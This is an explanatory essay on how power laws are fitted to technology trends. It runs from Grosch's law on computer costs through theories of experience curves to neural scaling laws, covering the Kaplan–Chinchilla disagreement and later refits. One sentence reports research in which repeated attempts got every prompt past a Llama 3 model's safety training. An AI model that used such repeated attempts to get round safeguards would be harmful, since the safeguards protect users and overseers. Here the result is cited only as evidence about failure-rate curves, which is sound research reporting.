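The main evidence came later, from Kenneth Knight, who collected figures for 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963. Knight estimated each machine's power from its speed and memory, separately for scientific and commercial work, and asked 43 engineers, programmers and others how much memory should count. He fitted the logarithm of rental cost to the logarithm of power, with a separate intercept for each period but the same slope for all periods. Sharpe's *The Economics of Computers* (1969) reports these results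 alongside two other studies. In one, Martin Solomon compared five models in IBM's System/360 range, and in the other, Susan Allerdice and two colleagues used published timings for six tasks.

| Study | Machines | Task | Exponent of power against cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1950–1962 | Scientific | 1.9 |
| Knight | 1950–1962 | Commercial | 2.2 |
| Knight | 1962–1966 | Scientific | 3.1 |
| Knight | 1962–1966 | Commercial | 2.5 |
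| Solomon | 5 IBM models | Matrix multiplication | 2.0 |
| Solomon | 5 IBM models | Scanning fields of data | 1.5 |
| Allerdice and colleagues | 22 | Matrix inversion | 3.8 |
| Allerdice and colleagues | 67 | Sorting | 1.4 |

Sharpe concluded that economies of scale were real and on average close to Grosch's prediction. All the exponents are above 1, but they vary too much to establish a law with an exponent of 2. Doubling the budget would buy 2.7 times the power for sorting and 14 times for matrix inversion.

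Later analyses cast doubt on Knight's result. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refitted his data for 1950 to 1961 and obtained 2.38 for commercial work, but 3.56 for scientific work, where Knight had 1.92. Its author could not find the cause of this difference. Before making his final fit, Knight dropped machines that fell well short of the curve for their year, so his line is partly an envelope of the better machines. This may explain the difference. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) reports that individual years do not come close to Grosch's law when fitted separately, so the single slope also hides variation between years.

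Grosch's law was least accurate when customers paid for a much bigger machine than the market offered. Knight singled out the computers of the SAGE air-defence system, the Univac LARC and IBM's Stretch as exceptions. In his figures, Stretch cost 4.7 times as much per second as the IBM 7090, which had come out 18 months earlier. It did scientific work 3.8 times as fast, whereas Grosch's law predicts 22 times.

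#### Ways to get a slope near 2

Manufacturers may have created the pattern through their pricing. All these studies measured cost by the price customers paid. If a company sets the rent of each model in proportion to the square root of its power, the slope will be exactly 2, whatever the machines cost to build. Knight suspected this, and Grosch later said that the line had fitted for decades partly because companies used it to set prices. Solomon's five models are especially open to this explanation, since IBM set all five prices.

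The definition of power can also raise the slope. Sharpe imagines an analyst who measures power as memory times speed. Putting two identical computers in one box doubles the cost, memory and speed, so measured power quadruples. Knight's formula is less extreme because it uses the square root of memory for scientific work. Two computers in a box would still score 2.8 times as high as one, which gives a slope of 1.5 even though combining them saves nothing in building costs.

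The exponent also depends on the direction of the fit. Least squares treats all the scatter as error in the variable being predicted, so predicting cost from power and then inverting the formula gives a steeper slope than predicting power from cost. The shallower slope equals the steeper one multiplied by the squared correlation. For updating a complete file, Allerdice and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 and an exponent of about 2.2. Fitting the same data the other way gives 1.6. For sorting, the exponent drops from 1.4 to 1.04, which leaves almost no economy of scale.

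Mixing different classes of machine can have the largest effect on the fitted slope. Suppose that within each class, twice the money buys exactly twice the power. Two small machines cost 1 and 3 units and deliver 1 unit of power per unit of cost. Two large machines cost 10 and 30 units and deliver 10 units of power per unit of cost, perhaps because they use newer components. A line fitted to all four on a log-log plot has a slope of 1.8 and an R-squared of 0.96, although neither class has any economies of scale. If the large machines deliver only a tenth of a unit of power per unit of cost, the slope falls to 0.2.

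That reversal resembles what happened when microprocessors made small computers cheap. Ein-Dor found in *Grosch’s law re-revisited* (1985) that the law seemed to hold within groups of computers of similar size and power but not between groups. Mendelson concluded in *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) that power rose in proportion to cost, with no economies of scale.

Measurement error could produce both findings from the same market, even though they look contradictory. Similar machines span a narrow range of power, so errors in measuring power account for much of the measured variation among them. If the errors account for half of the variance, a true slope of 1 for cost against power shrinks to 0.5, and inverting the formula makes power appear to grow as the square of cost. The whole market spans a much wider range, so the same errors matter much less and the slope stays close to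 1.

#### What buyers did

If the law is true, an organisation should buy one large computer and share it. Two machines costing one unit each give two units of power in total, but one machine costing two units gives four. The information-systems executive Paul Strassmann wrote in 1997 that IBM's sales force had used this reasoning to sell customers more capacity than they needed, and that it was also used to justify selling time on machines in big data centres. King (1984), in *Centralized vs. decentralized computing*, already called the argument over centralising long-standing.

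The advice was incomplete even where prices followed the law. In the example, the large machine is cheaper per calculation only if its owner uses more than half its capacity. Sharpe adds that sharing a computer brings overheads, communication costs and quarrels over whose work goes first. Whatever its cause, a low list price was a good reason to rent a large machine that year, but not to plan a computing department around large machines for the next decade.

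When cheap minicomputers seemed to contradict the law, Grosch replied that a useful system also needs disks, printers and software, which add to its cost. This is a fair objection to comparing bare processors, but it also lets a defender keep adding equipment until the slope fits the law. By the early 1990s microprocessors had displaced the mainframes and minicomputers on which the argument depended. Large computer systems still have economies of scale, but The Shape of Code attributes them to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over many machines.

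## Models that build a power law from simpler parts

In the Grosch example, mixing two classes of computer produced a slope that neither class had on its own. Mixing can also produce a power law from parts that each follow some other curve. Several theories of falling costs and of AI scaling work this way. Unlike a fitted line, each theory derives the exponent from something researchers could in principle measure separately, so that measurement could test the theory.

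### Repeated attempts at a set of problems

Suppose a program solves a problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Now take a large set of problems whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that all k tries fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to p = 1, which is 1/(k + 1).

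| Tries k | Failure rate, p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | Average over all p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.091 |
| 100 | about 10^−30 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | about 10^−301 | about 10^−46 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 |

On a log-log plot, the average failure rate has a slope of −0.74 over the first tenfold increase in tries, −0.96 over the second and −1.00 over the third. After k tries, most of the remaining failures come from problems whose chance of success per try, p, is below about 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1/k of the problems are in that range. The easy problems tend to be solved first, so progress on the average slows even though it doesn't slow on any single problem.

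*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain a puzzle about language models. Brown and colleagues had found in 2024 that a model's average failure rate on a set of problems falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. (They plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same number once failures are rare.) Pythia, a family of open research models, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each individual problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

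The slope depends on how many very hard problems the set contains. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies that density. An even spread of p gives b = 1. With b = 0.3, the set has many more nearly impossible problems, and ten times as many attempts only halve the failure rate.

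If no problem in the set is nearly impossible, the average failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law. Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem on one try, is spread evenly between 0.01 and 1. The average failure rate after k tries is then 0.99^k/(k + 1), which is close to the earlier value of 1/(k + 1) after ten tries but about 23,000 times smaller after 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues explain a known exception to the power law this way. In tests of how often repeated attempts can get past a model's safety training, every prompt succeeded against one version of Llama 3 within the permitted number of attempts, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law.

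The theorem also allows success at large k to be forecast from success rates on single attempts. The method fits a curve to the distribution of p and uses it to calculate the average success rate for k attempts. For problems that the model never solved in the sample, the fit uses only their number. On artificial data with a known exponent, the method had about a tenth of the error of a line fitted to the log-log plot, and it could match that line's accuracy with 100 to 10,000 times less computing.

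It is still unclear why p should have such a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law. If so, the exponent depends on the set of problems as well as the model, and someone could change it just by removing the hardest problems.

### Searching for a cheaper design

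The same integral appears in an older theory of the experience curve. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) treats falling costs as the result of random search among a fixed set of possible designs. An engineer tries one design after another and keeps the cheapest so far. If the possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest cost after t tries is 1/(t + 1) on average. The typical design never improves, as in the earlier example of records from a crowd.

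*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains the power law intuitively. When the current cost is c, a new design beats it with probability c, and a successful design costs c/2 on average. Each success therefore roughly halves the cost and roughly doubles the number of attempts needed for the next one. Two exponentials again combine into a power law, but here a single mechanism produces both.

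Cheap designs may be rarer than they would be if costs were spread evenly. If the chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ, the lowest cost found after t draws falls as t^(−1/γ). Experience curves typically have an exponent of about a third, which requires γ = 3. Halving the target cost then makes a draw eight times less likely to meet it.

Muth's theory predicts more than the slope. Costs should fall slowly at first, then in irregular steps, and eventually stop falling because the set of possibilities is fixed. Random search from a uniform distribution produces an average of about 2.3 improvements between the 10th and 100th tries, and another 2.3 between the 100th and 1,000th. A factory that recorded every design it tried could check this count and estimate γ from the costs of the designs it rejected.

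#### Designs with interacting parts

In a real product, a change to one component often forces changes to others. McNerney and colleagues therefore gave each component a fixed number m of components whose costs it affects, including itself. Each attempt at improvement has three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for that component and the m − 1 others that depend on it.
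3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The new total has to be low for all m components together, so the chance of success is proportional to C^(γm), where C is the current cost. The average saving from a success is proportional to C. Multiplying the two gives the rate of progress:

dC/dt = −K·C^(γm + 1)

Here K is a constant, and for large t the solution falls as t^(−1/(γm)). With γ = 1, the learning rate is 50 per cent for components that don't interact (m = 1), 21 per cent for m = 3 and 13 per cent for m = 5. The total number of components affects only how long the slow start lasts.

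When m varies within a design, some components become bottlenecks. A component can improve when the engineer picks it or another component that affects it, and the easiest of these routes determines how fast it improves. The slowest component eventually accounts for most of the remaining cost, so it determines the exponent. In one simulated design, the bottleneck was a single component with m = 4 on its easiest route. The slope was −1/4, and costs fell in sudden drops after long pauses. In another design, four components with m = 2 were equally slow, and costs fell much more steadily with a slope of −1/2.

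To test this, an engineer could read m off a design structure matrix, a table that shows which components are affected when each one changes. Across technologies, the exponent should be inversely proportional to m. But γ is hard to measure separately, and m depends on whether the table lists whole systems or individual parts. The number of attempts is also unknown, so an analyst has to substitute cumulative production, research spending or time. If attempts grow in proportion to production, the theory gives Wright's law. If they grow exponentially with time, it gives the generalised Moore's law, so the theory cannot be used to decide between the two laws.

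Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested a version of the prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3 and 65 per cent a year. They used patents because they knew of a design structure matrix for only one technology with a known rate of improvement. They read 60 patents, collected 30 words that might signal a conflict between components, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", and kept the six best. The rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the count of these words (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation. This is decent evidence that interactions slow progress, but it doesn't test the exponent 1/(γm), because nobody knows how the number of such words relates to m.

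### Dividing up a data manifold

Theories of neural networks model loss instead of cost. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the data's intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Photographs of a clock may each have a million pixels, but if the two hands move independently and nothing else changes, d is 2. The photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images.

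The derivation treats a network with N parameters as something that divides the manifold into about N small regions and fits a straight piece to each:

1. If each region has side s, there are s^(−d) of them, so s = N^(−1/d).
2. A straight piece misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s².
3. The loss grows as the square of the miss, so it is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

The same exponent applies to a language model's loss above its floor. With d = 8, halving that excess takes four times as many parameters, and with d = 53 it takes about 10,000 times as many.

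Researchers can measure d without looking at the loss curve. They pass data through a trained network, treat the last layer's activity for each input as a point, and compare each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points if d is 2, but for only about one point in 1,000 if d is 10.

Sharma and Kaplan then varied d by making "teacher" networks with random weights, whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs. They trained "student" networks of different sizes to imitate these teachers. The measured dimension closely matched 4 divided by the exponent. When the loss was the error raised to a power q instead of squared, the exponent changed to 2q/d, as the theory requires. They also built a teacher that added two separate functions, one of three inputs and one of six. The slope depended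 on the larger of the two dimensions, not their sum, as the theory had also predicted. For these artificial tasks, the relation comes close to a structural law.

The evidence for language is much weaker. The exponent that Sharma and Kaplan used for language models, 0.076, corresponds to a dimension of about 53, but they measured at least 90 in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The theory requires only that d be at least 53, because its formula is an upper limit on the loss and a function with some simple structure can be easier to learn. A measurement below 53 would count against the theory, but a defender could dispute it because the method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions and usually gives too low a figure. Within a single passage of text the dimension was only about 7, which suggests that no single dimension describes language.

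### Learning skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the smooth manifold with a long list of separate skills, called quanta. A skill might be continuing a sequence of numbers or recalling a fact. The theory assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

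A network that has learned only the first n skills makes avoidable errors wherever the text calls for one of the others. Its loss above the floor is proportional to the total frequency of those missing skills, which scales as n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the exponent for parameters is α. In D examples, the k-th skill occurs about D·k^(−(α+1)) times. If the network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it therefore learns roughly D^(1/(α+1)) skills, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

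To test this, Michaud and colleagues created 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed the assumed power law with α = 0.4. In each task, the network had to work out whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped suddenly, while the average over all the tasks fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. The theory's predictions for the exponents were less accurate. For the number of training steps, the theory gives 0.29, but the measured value was 0.45.

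The error probably comes from how long the theory expects each skill to take to learn. It assumes this time is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, but the rarer tasks took less time than that. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the assumption makes sense only for the simplest training method, which Michaud and colleagues did not use. If a network instead learns skills one after another at a steady pace, the exponent is α itself, here 0.4, so two theories with the same list of skills can predict different slopes.

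For real language, Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh that did not fit the trend. This implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.083. To look for the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by how changing each of its parameters would affect the prediction. Tokens with similar patterns presumably rely on the same skill. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24.

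The reported uncertainty in the slope is at least 0.2, and the same method gave −1.1 on the artificial tasks, where the true slope was −1.4. An error of 0.2 around −1.24 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes most plausible exponents, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory.

Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several skills, but Michaud and colleagues admit that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites newer evidence that language models do improve suddenly on particular groups of examples, even though these gains are not visible in the average loss. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, whereas the original theory orders skills by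 frequency alone.

### Does the power law come from the data?

The quantization model derives a power law in the loss by assuming a power law in how often each skill is used. Muth complained that some theories of the experience curve "assume precisely what they attempt to explain", and the same objection applies to the quantization model unless someone can measure the assumed power law separately.

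Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closer to doing so. Their theory uses two properties of text:

- The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−v).
- The uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the reader sees more of the preceding text, roughly as n^(−u) for n earlier tokens.

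In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent links of a size proportional to P^(−1/2). A network can therefore use real links only up to the distance n at which their size, proportional to n^(−v), falls to that level. This distance is proportional to P^(1/(2v)), and substituting it into the second formula gives a loss above the floor proportional to P^(−u/(2v)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured u and v in a collection of simple AI-written stories and in a set of Wikipedia articles. They then trained language models on samples of increasing size, and the slopes closely matched the predictions. The theory also gives a way to rescale the loss curves for different context lengths so that they coincide, and the rescaled curves roughly did. This is a harder test than matching one slope, because a wrong value of u or v would stop the curves from coinciding. Directly counting long sequences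 of tokens is not feasible, however, so they estimated u from the losses of trained networks. The predictions are therefore not fully independent of the results they were compared with.

A model's loss can also follow a power law when its training data do not. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, January 2026) describes experiments on a network of about 8,000 points joined by roughly 50,000 randomly placed links. Each point has around 13 links, and there are no hubs. A small language model learns to predict the next step of a random walk, which moves from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither the links nor the walks follow a power law, and the influence of earlier positions on the walk decays exponentially.

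The loss above the floor still fell as a power law in both the number of parameters (average exponent 1.03) and the amount of data (average exponent 0.75). Power-law fits had about 7 times less squared error than exponential fits for parameters, and 24 times less for data. On a graph with only 1,000 points, the exponents dropped to 0.67 for parameters and 0.68 for data.

Ordinary sampling error can explain part of this result. Someone who estimated a table of probabilities by counting how often each step occurs would have a loss above the floor proportional to 1/D, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The language model's loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75. Barkeshli and colleagues don't derive that exponent or the one for parameters.

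The experiments show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data don't, but a power law in the data could still determine the exponent for language. When Barkeshli and colleagues switched from text generated from token-pair frequencies to real text, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 to about 0.5. The manifold theory doesn't obviously apply to the random walks either, because the data are separate symbols with no evident surface to divide. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might instead develop inside the network during training.

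They also caution that the fitted exponents were sensitive to the range of data in the fit, and that the random-graph results depended on carefully tuned training settings. Small models often fall short because they are hard to train, not because they are too small to represent the answer. With ideal training at every size, the power law in parameters might disappear. It is also easy for a power law to fit better than an exponential, so a curve that falls more slowly, such as the stretched exponential, would have been a stricter comparison.

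### One slope, several mechanisms

Each of these theories can produce almost any slope, given the right input. The table shows the input each one needs for a slope of −0.5 and what a researcher would have to measure to check it.

| Theory | Input that gives a slope of −0.5 | Separate measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Density of success rates proportional to p^(−0.5) near zero | Success rates on single attempts |
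| Muth's search | Halving the target cost makes success 4 times rarer (γ = 2) | Costs of all designs tried, including failures |
| Design complexity | Each component affects one other (m = 2, with γ = 1) | Design structure matrix |
| Data manifold | Data with 8 dimensions | Distances between points in the last layer |
| Quantization | Skill frequencies proportional to k^(−1.5) | Frequencies of separate skills |

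The line alone does not show which row applies, so someone could choose any row that suits the subject. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) likewise warns that one observed pattern can fit several incompatible idealised models.

The loss exponent a theory has to match may also be wrong. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Pythia losses that Michaud and colleagues had used, allowing for a floor on the loss, and the exponent nearly doubled. With the new exponent, the expected slope of the skill frequencies would move from −1.08 to about −1.16. The measured slope of −1.24 has an error of at least 0.2, so it is consistent with both.

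Matching two slopes from the same system is a harder test for a model than matching one. If the parameter exponent is 0.5, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.33, while some other theories predict that the two exponents are equal. An experiment could detect that difference. For a parameter exponent of 0.076, the predictions are 0.071 and 0.076, too close to separate with existing data. Michaud and colleagues compared their rule with published exponents and found the data too messy to decide. The random walks fit neither rule. Their parameter exponent was 1.03, so the data exponent should have been 0.51 or 1.03, but it was 0.75.

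## Neural scaling laws: controlled experiments and their fitted frontier

Neural scaling laws differ from most technology trends because the slopes that those theories are meant to match come from experiments. A researcher training a language model chooses the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, which together determine the compute C. The researcher can then change N or D, train again and measure the loss, whereas nobody can repeat the history of solar power with half as many panels. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats the laws mainly as a guide to dividing a compute budget between N and D. Two leading laboratories reached very different conclusions about how to divide it.

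### One formula, many training curves

The most widely used formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted the constants and obtained E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The calculations below use these values unless otherwise noted.

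Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as many tokens. The table shows the loss the formula gives for three model sizes.

| Compute (operations) | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.86 | 3.94 |
| 10^22 | 2.24 | 2.14 | 2.27 |
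| 10^24 | 2.19 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

Each column is one model's training curve. The loss falls as the model trains on more text, then levels off at a floor specific to that model, which is 2.17 for the smallest. The compute-optimal curve follows the lowest loss at each compute budget, here 2.55, 2.14 and 1.96. It is the mathematical envelope of the training curves, and no single model follows it.

To find the envelope, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, and three power laws follow:

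- The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), here C^0.51.
- The best amount of data grows as C^(α/(α+β)), here C^0.49.
- The loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), here C^(−0.178).

A researcher can move along the fitted frontier by training a larger model on more data with the same recipe, whereas no athlete could move along the envelope of running records, which joined sprinters to marathon runners. Within the range that the experiments cover, a neural scaling law therefore passes the part of the test for a structural law that most trend lines fail. Researchers have not yet agreed on a mechanism that determines α and β.

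### What a small exponent costs

Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They fitted a power law with no floor on the loss and found that, when they allocated compute efficiently, the loss fell as C^(−0.050), where C is the amount of compute. At that slope, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later estimates and converts one of them to an exponent of 0.048.

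Hoffmann's formula gives a steeper slope of −0.178, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes only about 49 times the compute. The formula puts that floor at 1.82, so no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 2.55.

The two slopes are compatible, because ignoring a floor makes a slope look shallower. At 10^20 operations, about the largest budget in Kaplan's experiments, only 29 per cent of the loss lies above the floor, so the apparent slope is −0.051. At 10^24 operations it is −0.013. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) roughly recovered Kaplan's exponent from Hoffmann's formula by leaving out the floor, using small models and counting parameters as Kaplan had.

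### How fast should a model grow?

The most important practical disagreement was about model size. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, as compute C increases, the best number of parameters N grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens D as C^0.27. By this result, a laboratory with 1,000 times the compute should train a model 155 times as large on 6.5 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which followed the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

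Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all continue. When data was the bottleneck, they found that loss fell as D^(−0.095), where D is dataset size. If D grows with compute C as C^0.27, loss falls only as C^(−0.026), more slowly than the C^(−0.050) they had fitted for compute. The two lines cross at a budget of roughly 10^24 operations, with large uncertainty, and beyond that point at least one of the laws must fail.

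Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that N and D should both grow as about C^0.50, so 1,000 times the compute means 32 times as much of each. Their rule of thumb was 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla did better on almost every task. Although the formula gives only a slightly lower loss for Chinchilla (1.97) than for Gopher (2.00), a well-proportioned model could have reached Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute.

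#### Counting the embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues counted a language model's parameters without its embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the models in Hoffmann's study and found that a model with n non-embedding parameters has about n + 47,491·n^(1/3) parameters in total.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings | Total | Share of embeddings |
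|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10.2 million | 20.2 million | 51% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion | 5% |

From the top row to the bottom, the parameter count without embeddings grows 1,000-fold, but the total grows only 182-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes small models seem to grow faster than they do.

Pearce and Song simulated what this would have done to Kaplan's result. They used Hoffmann's formula to generate training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings, and fitted a line to the frontier. The fitted exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann's original ones, although the formula's exponent is close to 0.5. The true relation in this range is not a power law, so the fitted line is only a local approximation. They then trained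 five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

#### Warmup and tuning

Tomer Porian and colleagues took a more direct route in 2024 by reproducing Kaplan's experiment and correcting its parts one at a time. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* lists the three factors that they found:

- Kaplan's compute count left out the work of the model's last layer.
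- The warmup, during which training starts with very small adjustments, was too long for small models.
- The settings of the training algorithm were not adjusted to the size of the model.

Correcting all three lowered the exponent for model size from 0.88 to about 0.50. Kaplan and colleagues gave 0.88 for training with a fixed batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) and 0.73 after allowing for better batch sizes. The warmup introduced bias because a small model on a small budget spent much of its run warming up, so it appeared to need more text than it did. As a result, the estimate of the best amount of data was too high at small budgets and grew too slowly with compute.

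#### A recollection from OpenAI

Hoffmann and colleagues had offered another explanation, based on the learning rate. In AI training, this is the size of each adjustment to the parameters and is unrelated to Wright's law. Researchers usually lower it gradually along a cosine curve that ends near zero. Part-way through a run planned for 130 billion tokens, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than in a run planned to stop at that point. Researchers who use one schedule for every run can therefore misjudge how much a model gains from more text.

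In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI, described this as a bug in the original experiment. According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report on Almeida's blog post, every model got about 130 billion tokens with a cosine learning-rate schedule. The loss flattened as the learning rate approached zero, which made it look as if the large models had nothing more to learn. Almeida also admitted that he had missed the problem at the time.

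The details of the news report need some caution, because *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) traced the report's most striking claim, about the efficiency of French-language models, to a reader's comment under the blog post.

Almeida's account is a recollection, whereas the other explanations rest on repeatable experiments. Those experiments are evidence against the learning-rate schedule as the main cause. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that Porian and colleagues recovered Hoffmann's law with a constant learning rate. When Pearce and Song switched from Kaplan's schedule to Hoffmann's in tiny models, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.49, though it should have fallen if the schedule were the main cause. Almeida may well be right about how OpenAI ran the experiment, but OpenAI's way of counting parameters and compute explains more of the gap.

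#### The correction to the correction

Hoffmann's paper also contained an error in one of its three methods for estimating the best model size. That method, which fitted the formula directly, gave an exponent of 0.46, while the other two gave about 0.50. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the program stopped too early.

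For Chinchilla's compute budget, the published constants give an optimum of 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give 73 billion parameters and 18 tokens per parameter, close to the model that DeepMind built. The published margin of error was also implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that it would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500.

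Other work had already used the faulty constants. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* lists a study of the trade-off between training and running costs, an estimate of carbon footprints and a popular blog post by nostalgebraist. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter still held because the other two methods had not depended on that fit.

### Conditions behind the 20-to-1 rule

The rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but companies usually also have to pay to run the model. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. According to the refitted formula, a 34-billion-parameter model could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the smaller model saves about 52 billion operations per token.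 These savings offset its extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, which a popular model can process quickly. The formula's constants come from older training data, so these figures are rough.

The formula also assumes that the model never reads the same text twice. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) considers a laboratory that has run out of new text but not of compute. It adds a term for overfitting, which grows with the number of repetitions and the size of the model, and another for the gain from combining several models. With 5 trillion tokens, the 20-to-1 rule gives a maximum of 250 billion parameters. Under the paper's formula, the best size keeps growing with compute and reaches about 7,000 times that number at 10^29 operations, counting the parameters of all the combined models. This is a very long extrapolation,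 but the result follows from changing one condition that the original experiments held fixed.

### Equally good fits, different forecasts

To forecast a large training run, a laboratory fits the formula to a scaling ladder of smaller runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how tightly these smaller runs constrain the forecast. The usual procedure starts from thousands of rough guesses for the five constants, improves each guess until the error stops falling, and keeps the best result. This produces one curve but does not show whether a very different curve would fit equally well.

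Mlodozeniec and Frei ran this procedure on four published ladders, including Hoffmann's data and Meta's for Llama 3. For each ladder, they then searched for other sets of constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run. Across the ladders, the two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The search might have missed more extreme fits, so the true ranges could be wider.

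Part of this spread comes from poor fitting. The standard procedure ended with an error between 2 and 180 per cent above the lowest possible error, and a better fit would have ruled out some of the alternatives. To see how much ambiguity remains after careful fitting, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides all possible constants into boxes and calculates the smallest error that any point in each box could have. It discards the boxes where even this error is too high and splits the rest. On an artificial ladder, two curves within 1 per cent of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. This example shows how large the ambiguity can be, but it may not be typical. For the real ladders, the same calculation at such a tight tolerance required too much computation.

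Two curves illustrate the trade-off between floor and exponent. Curve A is 1.817 + 0.736·(C/10^20)^(−0.178), and curve B is 1.75 + 0.808·(C/10^20)^(−0.165).

| Compute | Loss, curve A | Loss, curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.56 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 3 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 1.97 |

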